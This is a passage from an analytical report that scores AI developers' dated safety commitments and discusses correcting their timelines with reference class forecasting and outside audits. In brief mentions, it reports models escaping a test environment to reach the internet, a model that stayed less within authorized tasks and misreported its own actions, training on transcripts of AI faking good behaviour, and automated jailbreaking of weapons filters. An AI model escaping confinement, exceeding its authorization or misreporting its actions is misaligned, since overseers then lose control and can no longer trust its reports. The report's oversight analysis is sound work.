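The dispute depends largely on which document the law makes binding. If it is the May document, OpenAI published it four months after the law took effect and then departed from it in three releases. If it is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI met the legal date easily, and the missing tiers may not matter. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, a risk covered by the law's definition of catastrophic harm. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the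 internet, so the missing assessment concerned an actual problem.

The allegation comes from a critic, not from a court or the state. It is more precise than any complaint possible under the Seoul commitments because it compares a specific written promise with specific releases. The law seems to have had a modest effect on publication, since two of the best-known developers wrote new documents that cite or respond to regulation.

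Fining developers for breaking their own rules may also encourage them to write fewer or vaguer ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. One violation could therefore cost such a company at most 0.2 percent of its revenue, compared with up to 4 percent under the GDPR. That is probably too little to make a company rewrite its framework, though a public finding that it broke its own rules could cost it more than the fine.

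### OpenAI's safety dates

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with it, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

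OpenAI's promise was not strictly due until July 2027. Spread evenly, 20 percent over four years is 5 percent a year, but OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of it near the end. It never published a schedule, so outsiders could not tell whether the team was behind until people left and talked to reporters. Once the team was gone, it made little sense to ask whether OpenAI would reach 20 percent by 2027.

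Media Manager, OpenAI's tool for creators, would have let artists and writers tell the company which works they owned and whether it could train on them. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 and said it was aiming to have it in place "by 2025". The tool was not available when 2025 began. Even if "by 2025" is read generously to mean some time in that year, OpenAI does not appear to have launched it then.

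OpenAI has kept other dates. In May 2024 it gave a new board committee 90 days to review its safety and security processes. The committee completed the review, and OpenAI published the recommendations on 16 September, three weeks after the 90 days ended. This was consistent with its commitment, which was to publish after the full board had considered them. In September 2025, a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI said that parents would be able to link their accounts to their children's within a month. It launched these parental controls 27 days later.

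The promises that OpenAI kept were short and specific, and they needed little from the rest of the company. Its board committee had to produce a set of recommendations, and the parental controls were a product feature. The Superalignment team needed a large share of OpenAI's computing power for years, and every other team wanted that computing power too. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review of time predictions found the same divide between small and large tasks. Lawsuits and publicity may also have pushed OpenAI to deliver the parental controls. Outsiders can't infer much from either kept promise about how OpenAI would handle a long and expensive one.

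### A capability goal met on time

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI says it met that goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

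Outsiders could only partly check whether OpenAI met the goal, because OpenAI wrote the definition and judged the result. The definition also doesn't say how often the system has to succeed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Those figures are compatible with the definition, since an intern works under direction. Under a stricter definition, such as finishing most tasks of that length unaided, OpenAI would have missed the goal.

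OpenAI reached an ambitious capability goal in eleven months but abandoned its largest safety promise after ten months. Altman called the research goals the "core thrust" of the company's research program, whereas the safety team had to compete for computing power. A company is more likely to meet a deadline if it commits its best people and most of its resources to the work. Investors and customers also reward capability directly, while the benefit of a safety measure is often that no harm occurs.

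One pair of promises can't establish a pattern, and developers also miss release dates for new models. Musk said xAI would release Grok 3 by the end of 2024, but it came out in February 2025. Safety work sometimes causes the delay. In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed a model with freely downloadable weights before releasing it that August, and Altman said the second delay was for more safety tests.

The clearest case came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within the tasks it was authorized to do, and the other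 tested whether it reported its own actions accurately.

This was a miss if scored as a release date. But it counts as a hit on the promise, made in both the Seoul commitments and OpenAI's own framework, not to deploy a model whose risks the company can't control. Neither the hit rate nor the slip ratio includes such promises, because they have no date. Outsiders could not inspect the tests or the standard for passing them, but giving up a planned product is costly, so it is better evidence that the company takes safety seriously than a statement saying so. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *AI #195*.

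OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't seem to think that voluntary restraint is enough. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules the same weekend that OpenAI described its progress in automating research.

### Safety reports and release dates

In 2023 the White House obtained commitments from AI companies that included publishing reports on their models' capabilities, limits and safety tests. A report is most useful on the day people can start using the model, so the time between the model's release and the report's publication is a simple measure of delay.

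Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety report, on 16 April. Google said that the March version was experimental and that the card would come when the model was generally available, which happened in June. By that definition the card was two months early, although people had already been able to use the model for three weeks without it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

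xAI took six weeks to publish a model card for Grok 4, which it released on 9 July 2025 and documented on 20 August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report at all, and explained that the model was not a frontier model. Meta published the model card for Llama 4 with the model on 5 April.

Google and OpenAI each argued that its promise didn't cover the release in question. This may be true, since an experimental version has a different purpose from a finished product and a small model may add no new risk. But the company decides which label applies, and can do so after choosing a release date. The US agencies that cut their lists of mission-critical systems had the same freedom, though OMB at least published the length of the list every quarter.

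### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 promises. It scores 16 companies on the eight commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangerous behavior. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, based on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 percent) and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

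Companies met 53.3 percent of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 76.7 and Microsoft at 73.3. Meta and Amazon each scored 66.7 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. The study doesn't cover xAI because it had not signed the commitments.

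Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files someone would have to steal to copy a trained model. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. The company scores support the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, and if the remaining two companies met one each, the average is 16.7 percent.

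These scores measure conduct, not directly whether companies met deadlines. However, the White House said the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments immediately, which would make them due the day each company signed. On that reading, anything missing at the end of 2024 was 17 months overdue for the seven companies that signed in July 2023 and five months overdue for Apple. But a zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. For example, a company may protect its model weights well and have good reason not to describe how.

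Other features of the method raise the scores. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically earned all four points for labeling AI-generated content, worth 13 percentage points of their total. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

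Much of the initial disagreement between the scorers came from vague wording. One commitment was to empower companies' trust and safety teams, and only Google and Inflection met the researchers' test for that. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they did about each part of such a promise six months after making it. The 2023 commitments had no reporting date and no one to monitor them. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories a year later what they had done, six replied.

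### Commitments that companies later weaken

A company can also keep a date and loosen the promise afterwards. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that a third-party review had found the leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. That week the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, in which seven experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that the index found companies had reversed bans on military use and abandoned earlier red lines.

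OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The 2023 version covered persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs. The new version left it out, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other policies. The new version also said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. A tracker that checked only whether OpenAI had published a framework by February 2025 would have counted the commitment as met both before and after the revision.

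Not every revision weakens a framework. METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for updates, and rules written in 2023 would have missed risks that developers have found since. OpenAI restored harmful manipulation as a category in the document it published in May 2026. An outsider can see what a company dropped and added by comparing the dated versions in order.

### The next dates

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. The plan set no deadlines, so there are no dates to judge the companies against. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

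These commitments came in December, after the companies met with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The list includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

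The White House published these dates on 3 December, so the companies had 28 days for the first set. OpenAI gave itself about as long for parental controls, and most of the steps are similarly small. A company that had started on them after signing in September could finish comfortably. It can also meet the December date having done very little, because it only has to hire the auditor, who has no deadline for finishing any work, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley required the auditor's opinion to appear in the annual report. The board meeting is the weakest item, since a company that aimed to hold one and didn't would still have kept its word.

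The roadmaps may matter most, because if the companies publish them on time, outsiders will have six sets of dated forecasts for the same kind of safety controls, all made in the same month.

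## How has Anthropic met and graded its own dated safety goals?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published its Frontier Safety Roadmap since February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company gives each goal a target date, logs every change and later announces whether it met the goal. For some goals, it also said at the start how confident it was. It keeps the original wording of closed goals online, so outsiders can check its grades and score the goals themselves.

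### From commitments to goals

The roadmap is part of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if its models reached a new level of capability before the matching safeguards were in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI.

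Anthropic loosened several requirements over the next two years. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It explained that the shorter interval made teams test often at the expense of testing well. AI Productivity, a news site, reported that Anthropic also admitted gaps in its compliance with the first version of the policy. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

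In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against the theft of its models and their use in making weapons. That month it also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk, which came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may be right, but the change made a requirement easier to meet just as it took effect. This was a redefinition, though Anthropic recorded it openly. Other changes made the policy stricter, such as a new threshold in 2024 for models that could speed up AI research.

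Anthropic went much further in the February 2026 version, dropping the implied promise to pause and turning the strongest security standard, meant to stop states from stealing models, into a recommendation for the whole industry. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund point out that the old promise always had an escape clause, and that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections.

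Anthropic introduced the roadmap in the same version. It describes the goals as public goals that it will grade openly, not as "hard commitments." It publishes them mainly because it believes that a public date makes its own safety work harder to put off. That work needs many departments to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities.

### Twelve goals

Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026, two in April and two in October. Seven are closed. The table takes their wording from Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026). The archive counts the "moonshot" security projects as one goal, but the table lists their three parts separately because each had its own date.

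| Goal | Set | Target | Stated confidence | Outcome | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April | High | Finished 29 March, no follow-up goal | Completed |
| Choose and begin one to three moonshot security projects | 19 February | 1 April | High | Two projects begun by 2 April | Completed |
| Publish policy proposals on AI risk | 19 February | 1 July | None | Document dated June | Fulfilled |
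| Uphold Claude's constitution | 19 February | 1 October | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly done | Retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Done 6 October | Completed |
| Secure research environment, phase 1 | 2 April | 15 May, moved to 30 September | None | Inventory and prototype, little work on physical security | "Broadly achieved" |
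| Prototype of provable inference | 2 April | 30 September | None | Prototype built, project renamed | Achieved in full |

The data-retention goal concerned customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep, which makes misuse harder to detect. In the goal's summary, Anthropic said it would set new roadmap goals based on a report. In the details, it committed only to publishing a new goal within six weeks or announcing that it wouldn't. On 5 May, just over five weeks after finishing the report, Anthropic announced that it would not publish a new goal because other internal processes would keep the work moving. That meets the detailed wording but not the summary. The report is internal, so outsiders cannot verify its existence or quality.

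The policy goal was easier to check because the result is public. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But the goal required only a set of "ambitious" proposals, so almost any serious policy paper could meet it.

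The jailbreak goal had the clearest test. Jailbreaks are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and Anthropic pays outsiders to find them through a bug bounty program. It promised to develop an internal method that could get past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants combined. It then compared an automated system with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

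This is a strong result, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had not published the full write-up when it closed the goal. The test also measured less than the goal's name, "world-class internal red-teaming", suggests, because beating the bounty program is easier than beating the best outside testers. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's August report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. The August report covered the period up to mid-July, before the automated system was finished.

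The other five goals are still open.

| Open goal | Set | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | 19 October | 15 December 2026 |
| Automated investigations of attacks that misuse Claude | February | 1 January 2027 |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, which AI checks for threats | February | 1 January 2027 |
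| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 19 October | 15 January 2027 |
| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a list of security improvements | February | 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic can easily meet its goal on the pace of development, because it promised to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one.

### Two counts of the same goals

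Anthropic graded six of its seven closed goals as met (86 percent) and retired the other. It has not marked any goal as missed.

Anthropic met five of its seven dated goals (71 percent), judged by their original wording and dates. Phase 1 of the secure research environment missed its date, and the constitution goal was incomplete on its due date. Two of the five successes are disputable. The goal of starting security projects by 1 April also required new goals and timelines for each project, which Anthropic published on 2 April. It may have settled them a day earlier, but if it didn't, the count falls to four. The inference project originally aimed to "provably" link a model's answers to a particular set of weights. Anthropic describes a prototype that checks the link but doesn't say how strong the proof is.

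Both counts also slightly overstate Anthropic's success because they stop before some goals are due. The jailbreak goal was due in January 2027 and counts as a hit because Anthropic finished early, but the two other goals due that month can't yet count as misses. Of the six goals whose original dates have passed, Anthropic met five by its own grades (83 percent) and four by the strict count (67 percent).

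### How redefinition explains the gap

The two counts differ on one goal, phase 1 of the secure research environment. The project was meant to simulate, on a very small scale, how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. Phase 1 was an inventory of the parts needed and a first analysis of costs and timelines, due by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. The work took 181 days instead of 43, a slip ratio of 4.2.

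Anthropic said it had moved the staff to its broader security goal, "leveling up", because that would do more for safety. If so, Anthropic chose the delay, and the 4.2 is weak evidence of how well it estimates its work. An outsider can't test the explanation without knowing how many people moved and what they finished. Anthropic has promised to try not to make goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", but a company with too few security engineers for two projects could still describe dropping one as a change of priorities.

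In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had completed the inventory and gone beyond phase 1 by building a prototype and running real workloads in it. It had not focused on the physical controls, and its update gives no cost estimates or timelines, so Anthropic itself decided which parts of the original project counted as substantive. The result was still better than the company had expected in May, when it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

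Anthropic also redefined its constitution goal, although the two counts agree that it did not meet the goal. Claude's constitution is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public version within 90 days of any relevant internal change. In July, it reworded this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording gives it a later deadline whenever it revises the text long before such a deployment.

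The goal had three other main parts. Anthropic made interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, an important part of its alignment assessments. It also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Finally, it checked its training data against the constitution, then stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

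According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic accidentally trained several generations of models on transcripts of AI systems faking good behavior. The filters meant to remove the transcripts were set up wrongly, and existing reviews missed the mistake for a long time. The discontinued check covered a later stage of training, so it might not have caught this problem. Stopping a check that finds nothing may be sensible, but an empty result is reassuring only if someone has shown that the check can find such errors.

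Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due, and said it would reflect on which alignment goals work best. Its roadmap still says Anthropic expects to be "consistently implementing" measures to uphold the constitution by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, which the company thinks is plausible as soon as early 2027. Apart from the 90-day rule for updating the public text, no dated goal now supports that expectation.

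### Did stated confidence track the result?

Anthropic was highly confident about the data-retention report and the start of the security projects, both small tasks due within six weeks, and it met each goal on time or within a day of the deadline. It was only moderately confident about the jailbreak goal, a research problem whose progress it said was hard to predict, but it met that goal 87 days early, a slip ratio of 0.72.

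The constitution goal is the most informative because Anthropic rated its parts separately. It had moderate confidence in the interpretability work, which it reports as done. It had high confidence in the rest of the alignment assessments, but its tests on misaligned models, which were part of that work, fell short. So the shortfall came in a part it had been more confident about, although it had warned at the time that it would need to do more of these tests.

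Anthropic gave no confidence level for phase 1, the one goal whose date moved. Four rated goals are too few to show whether its confidence levels are a useful guide, and they are harder to test because Anthropic stated them in words instead of percentages. "High confidence" could mean 75 percent or 95 percent, and a single miss would be much stronger evidence against a 95 percent forecast than against a 75 percent one.

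### What the public log is worth

The best argument for the practice is that it lets outsiders do the strict count. Anthropic's archive preserves the 15 May date and the original 90-day rule, and its log gives a reason for each change. The log also shows small mistakes, such as the roadmap giving the phase 1 date as 15 September in one place and 30 September in another for almost three months, until the company corrected it in July. OpenAI gave outsiders no such record for the computing power it promised its safety team.

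Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause, but became more positive after studying it. They think the roadmap makes it easier to judge how realistic the company's plans are, and that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. But they argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum staff or budget for the roadmap's goals. That would have made the May decision to move staff between projects easier to judge.

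Mowshowitz is more skeptical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change the contents at any time. By August Mowshowitz had come to value the company's regular Risk Reports for disclosing embarrassing failures, but no longer read Anthropic's rules literally, expecting the company to act on their purpose and change the wording when they became inconvenient. That description fits the roadmap's first eight months, from February to October 2026, fairly well, as Anthropic did most of the work it had described and changed the terms where it didn't.

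Both skeptics and sympathetic critics object to Anthropic grading itself. Williams and Freund write that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic withholds parts of the public roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. These reasons are sound, but the redactions make the security goals the hardest to check. When Anthropic reports in 2027 that it has made "a strong majority" of its planned security improvements, outsiders may not know what was on the full list.

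All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, receive the unredacted roadmap, so they can check how Anthropic grades its goals. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Missing a roadmap goal is not a breach, since the goals are not binding, but misreporting one arguably would be. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not of whether its safety measures worked.

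METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's self-assessments, the part of the February Risk Report on automated AI research, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR said that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. No outsider has published a comparable review of the roadmap grades.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It had discovered that conversations on the platforms where contractors rate its models had bypassed the filters. The original rating appears to have been made in good faith. Anthropic didn't know about the gap, and it said that other such gaps were probably more likely than it had thought. An honest grade for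 the jailbreak goal could also miss such gaps, because a better method of attacking the filters doesn't test traffic that never passes through them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in July, requires each Risk Report to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next is due by about February 2027. In it, Anthropic will have to describe the constitution goal either as a failure or only as a change to the roadmap.

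## How should an outsider correct a date that a developer sets for a safety measure?

Two of Anthropic's open goals are due on 1 January 2027. A regulator or customer who has to plan around such a date usually can't inspect the work, but can find out how similar promises turned out. They can then apply reference class forecasting, which uses the outcomes of comparable past cases (the reference class) to help correct a new forecast.

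### How reference class forecasting works

The forecaster first picks past cases that resemble the new one. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* recommends a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The forecaster then lists how all the cases turned out, including the worst, and places the new case in the middle of that distribution unless there is strong evidence that this team is better or worse than the others.

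Kahneman's curriculum team could have corrected its own forecast once its expert had recalled how comparable teams fared. About 40 percent of those teams had given up, and the expert rated this team slightly below average, so the outside forecast was at best a 60 percent chance of finishing, after at least seven years. The members had expected to need 18 to 30 months. They finished eight years later, taking 3.2 to 5.3 times as long as they had expected.

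The British government applies the method to transport projects by adding a percentage, called an uplift, to the planners' cost estimate. Its first uplifts for roads, published in 2004, came from 172 completed projects. Half had overrun their estimates by about 15 percent or less, and 80 percent had overrun by 32 percent or less. A road with an estimated cost of £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £132 million for an 80 percent chance. An outsider can correct a developer's date in the same way, using past slip ratios instead of past cost overruns.

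### Does it improve forecasts?

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, left out each of 18 road projects in turn, used the other 17 to calculate uplifts (percentages added to a cost estimate), and checked whether these would have covered the omitted project's cost. The uplift meant to be enough half the time was enough in 9 of the 18 cases, and the one meant to be enough 80 percent of the time was enough in 14 (78 percent). But this test is easy to pass, because in almost any set of numbers about half lie above the median of the others. Even a badly chosen set of projects would have scored well, and the result doesn't show whether the next road will resemble these 18.

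*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with the most common alternatives on data from real projects and found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. According to the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), the study covered 56 construction projects, and the narrowest reference class, projects from the same company, worked best.

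The best evidence from actual use comes from Britain, where the Treasury made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 large transport projects approved after the change with 50 public projects that the Treasury had reviewed before it. The average cost overrun was 38 percent for the earlier projects and 5 percent for the later ones. Sixty-two percent of the later projects finished within budget, against a target of 50 percent. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, 53 percent of 68 similar projects finished within budget, against a target of 70 percent.

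Some of the fall in Britain probably has other causes. The earlier group covered public procurement in general, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways and tunnels. A bigger budget also makes overruns rarer even if nobody understands the project better. The uplifts corrected the average but didn't make individual projects predictable. One later project cost 58 percent less than its budget and another cost 176 percent more. Park's comparison covers only costs, and the Department for Transport doesn't apply the method to dates.

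The government's 2020 review concluded that the method usually beats conventional estimates, especially early in a project, and works best when combined with a detailed estimate of the project itself. The consultancy that wrote the review also maintains the database behind the uplifts, so it has a stake in the method. But it also reported less favorable results, such as a study of 65 projects at a chemical company in which the method suited only large, uniform projects.

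Simply thinking about comparable cases seems to help too. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues gave political forecasters less than an hour of training in reasoning about probabilities. The trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones. According to the 2020 review, the part of the training that contributed the most was using comparison classes and base rates (how often similar events have happened).

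In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg doubted that the method would do much good where people misstate forecasts on purpose, because they don't want accurate forecasts. Kahneman disagreed, telling Park that it would still help if an independent body checked the forecasts against past results. An outsider can easily meet this condition, because they can make the correction without the developer's cooperation. But a developer that expects outsiders to add 50% to its timelines could respond by announcing even earlier dates.

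### Which past cases resemble an AI safety promise?

The choice of reference class can matter more than the later arithmetic. Many safety measures are largely computer projects, and the 2020 review has two classes for such projects. Among 1,318 projects worldwide, the median project finished on time, and a fifth took at least 58 percent longer than planned. Among 36 British projects, the median project took 51 percent longer, and a fifth took at least 140 percent longer. The British projects may have been larger or more political. Both classes meet the review's minimum of 20 cases, but an outsider correcting by the median would leave the date unchanged using the worldwide class and add about half the planned duration using the British one.

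Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes projects similar enough to compare. For safety promises, one important feature is the consequence of breaking them. The GDPR and Sarbanes-Oxley carried legal penalties, and supervisors at least demanded progress from the largest banks. Most AI safety promises carry no penalty, so other voluntary pledges may be a closer match.

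Many companies set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the results of 1,041 companies. They found that 633 (61 percent) had met their targets and 88 (8.5 percent) had failed. They could find no outcome for the other 320 (31 percent). The success rate is therefore 88 percent among companies with known outcomes, or 61 percent if unknown outcomes count as failures. The pandemic cut travel and production in 2020, which may have helped some companies succeed.

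When 2020 arrived, for example, Finnair's climate goal for that year was missing from its financial statements, and the airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Companies faced almost no consequences for missing their targets. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 16 of the 78 plainly admitted the failure in their reports. Only three of the failures appeared in the news, and investors did not react noticeably. New targets attracted wide coverage, and environmental rating agencies viewed them favorably. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target even if it later missed it.

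Companies did much worse on their pledges to end deforestation by 2020. In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of about 400 retailers and manufacturers, promised that within a decade its members would buy palm oil, soy, beef and paper only from sustainable sources. The Himalayan Times' *Can global corporations meet 2020 no-deforestation pledge* (2019) reported that the pledge didn't say whether it meant January or December 2020, and that members could set their own dates. Earthsight's *Not a single company on track to meet 2020 zero-deforestation deadline* (2019) reported that by March 2019, none of the companies with a 2020 commitment in the Forest 500, a ranking of influential companies and financial institutions, was on course to meet it.

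When the date came, no company could say it had removed deforestation from its supply chain. *Hundreds of Companies Promised to Help Save Forests. Did They?* reports that, according to the forum's sustainability director, many had not even tried. The forum launched a new initiative in 2020. FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* (2020) quotes the explanation that the forum's approach "was not agile enough". Global Canopy, the conservation group behind the Forest 500, reports that companies have since missed their 2025 targets too. It counts only 19 companies (4 percent) as leaders.

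Global Canopy is more hopeful about a coming EU law that will require companies to show that certain imports and exports are free of deforestation. Its *Forest 500 data shows regulation is driving corporate action on deforestation* (2026) reports that companies had begun tracing their supplies before the law applied. The group campaigns for the law, so it has a reason to emphasize the law's effects.

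A company can usually calculate each year whether it is meeting an emissions target. Ending deforestation depends on thousands of farms that a food company doesn't run, and the forum left members to decide what the deadline meant. Some AI safety promises, such as finishing a report or beating a bug bounty program, resemble emissions targets. Anthropic's promise to uphold Claude's constitution was closer to the deforestation pledge, because nobody could say exactly when it was complete. But an AI developer controls its own staff and computers, so it should do better than the food companies on most promises.

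### What outside checks change

Before correcting a forecast, an outsider needs to know how far to trust the claims of progress behind it. The strongest evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that gave auditors at some plants a reason to report accurately. Those auditors falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants cut their pollution.

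Under the White House commitments of December 2026, each developer is to hire its own external auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before the reform. A favorable report will be more credible if someone other than the developer chose the auditor, or if someone rechecks a sample of the work. Auditors of AI developers may still be more careful than those in Gujarat, since their clients are famous and the public is watching.

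Self-assessments can change as an independent check approaches, as they have among US defense contractors. These contractors score themselves on 110 cybersecurity requirements, and a perfect score is 110. MeriTalk (2026) reports a survey of 302 contractors in which the average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. Among those with a score, the share who were very or extremely confident in its accuracy fell from 94 percent in 2024 to 89 percent in 2025 and 65 percent in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* describes plans for independent assessors to check some contractors in the next phase of the program.

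The scores rose while contractors' trust in them fell. Contractors may have become less sure because someone was about to check the scores or because they had learned more about the requirements, or the survey may have reached different companies each year. The survey didn't compare the scores with the government's own assessments, so it can't show how far off the scores were.

Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* describes a contractor that filed a positive score while holding an assessment that put it at minus 142. The contractor corrected the score three months after receiving a subpoena and paid $4.6 million to settle the case. This one case can't show how common such large gaps are, because investigators look for the worst cases.

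The Department of Defense's *NIST Requirement Notice* ranks assessments in three levels of confidence, with the contractor's self-assessment the lowest. Outsiders could treat AI developers' progress reports the same way, giving the least weight to a developer's own word and the most to a check by someone the developer didn't choose.

### A worked correction

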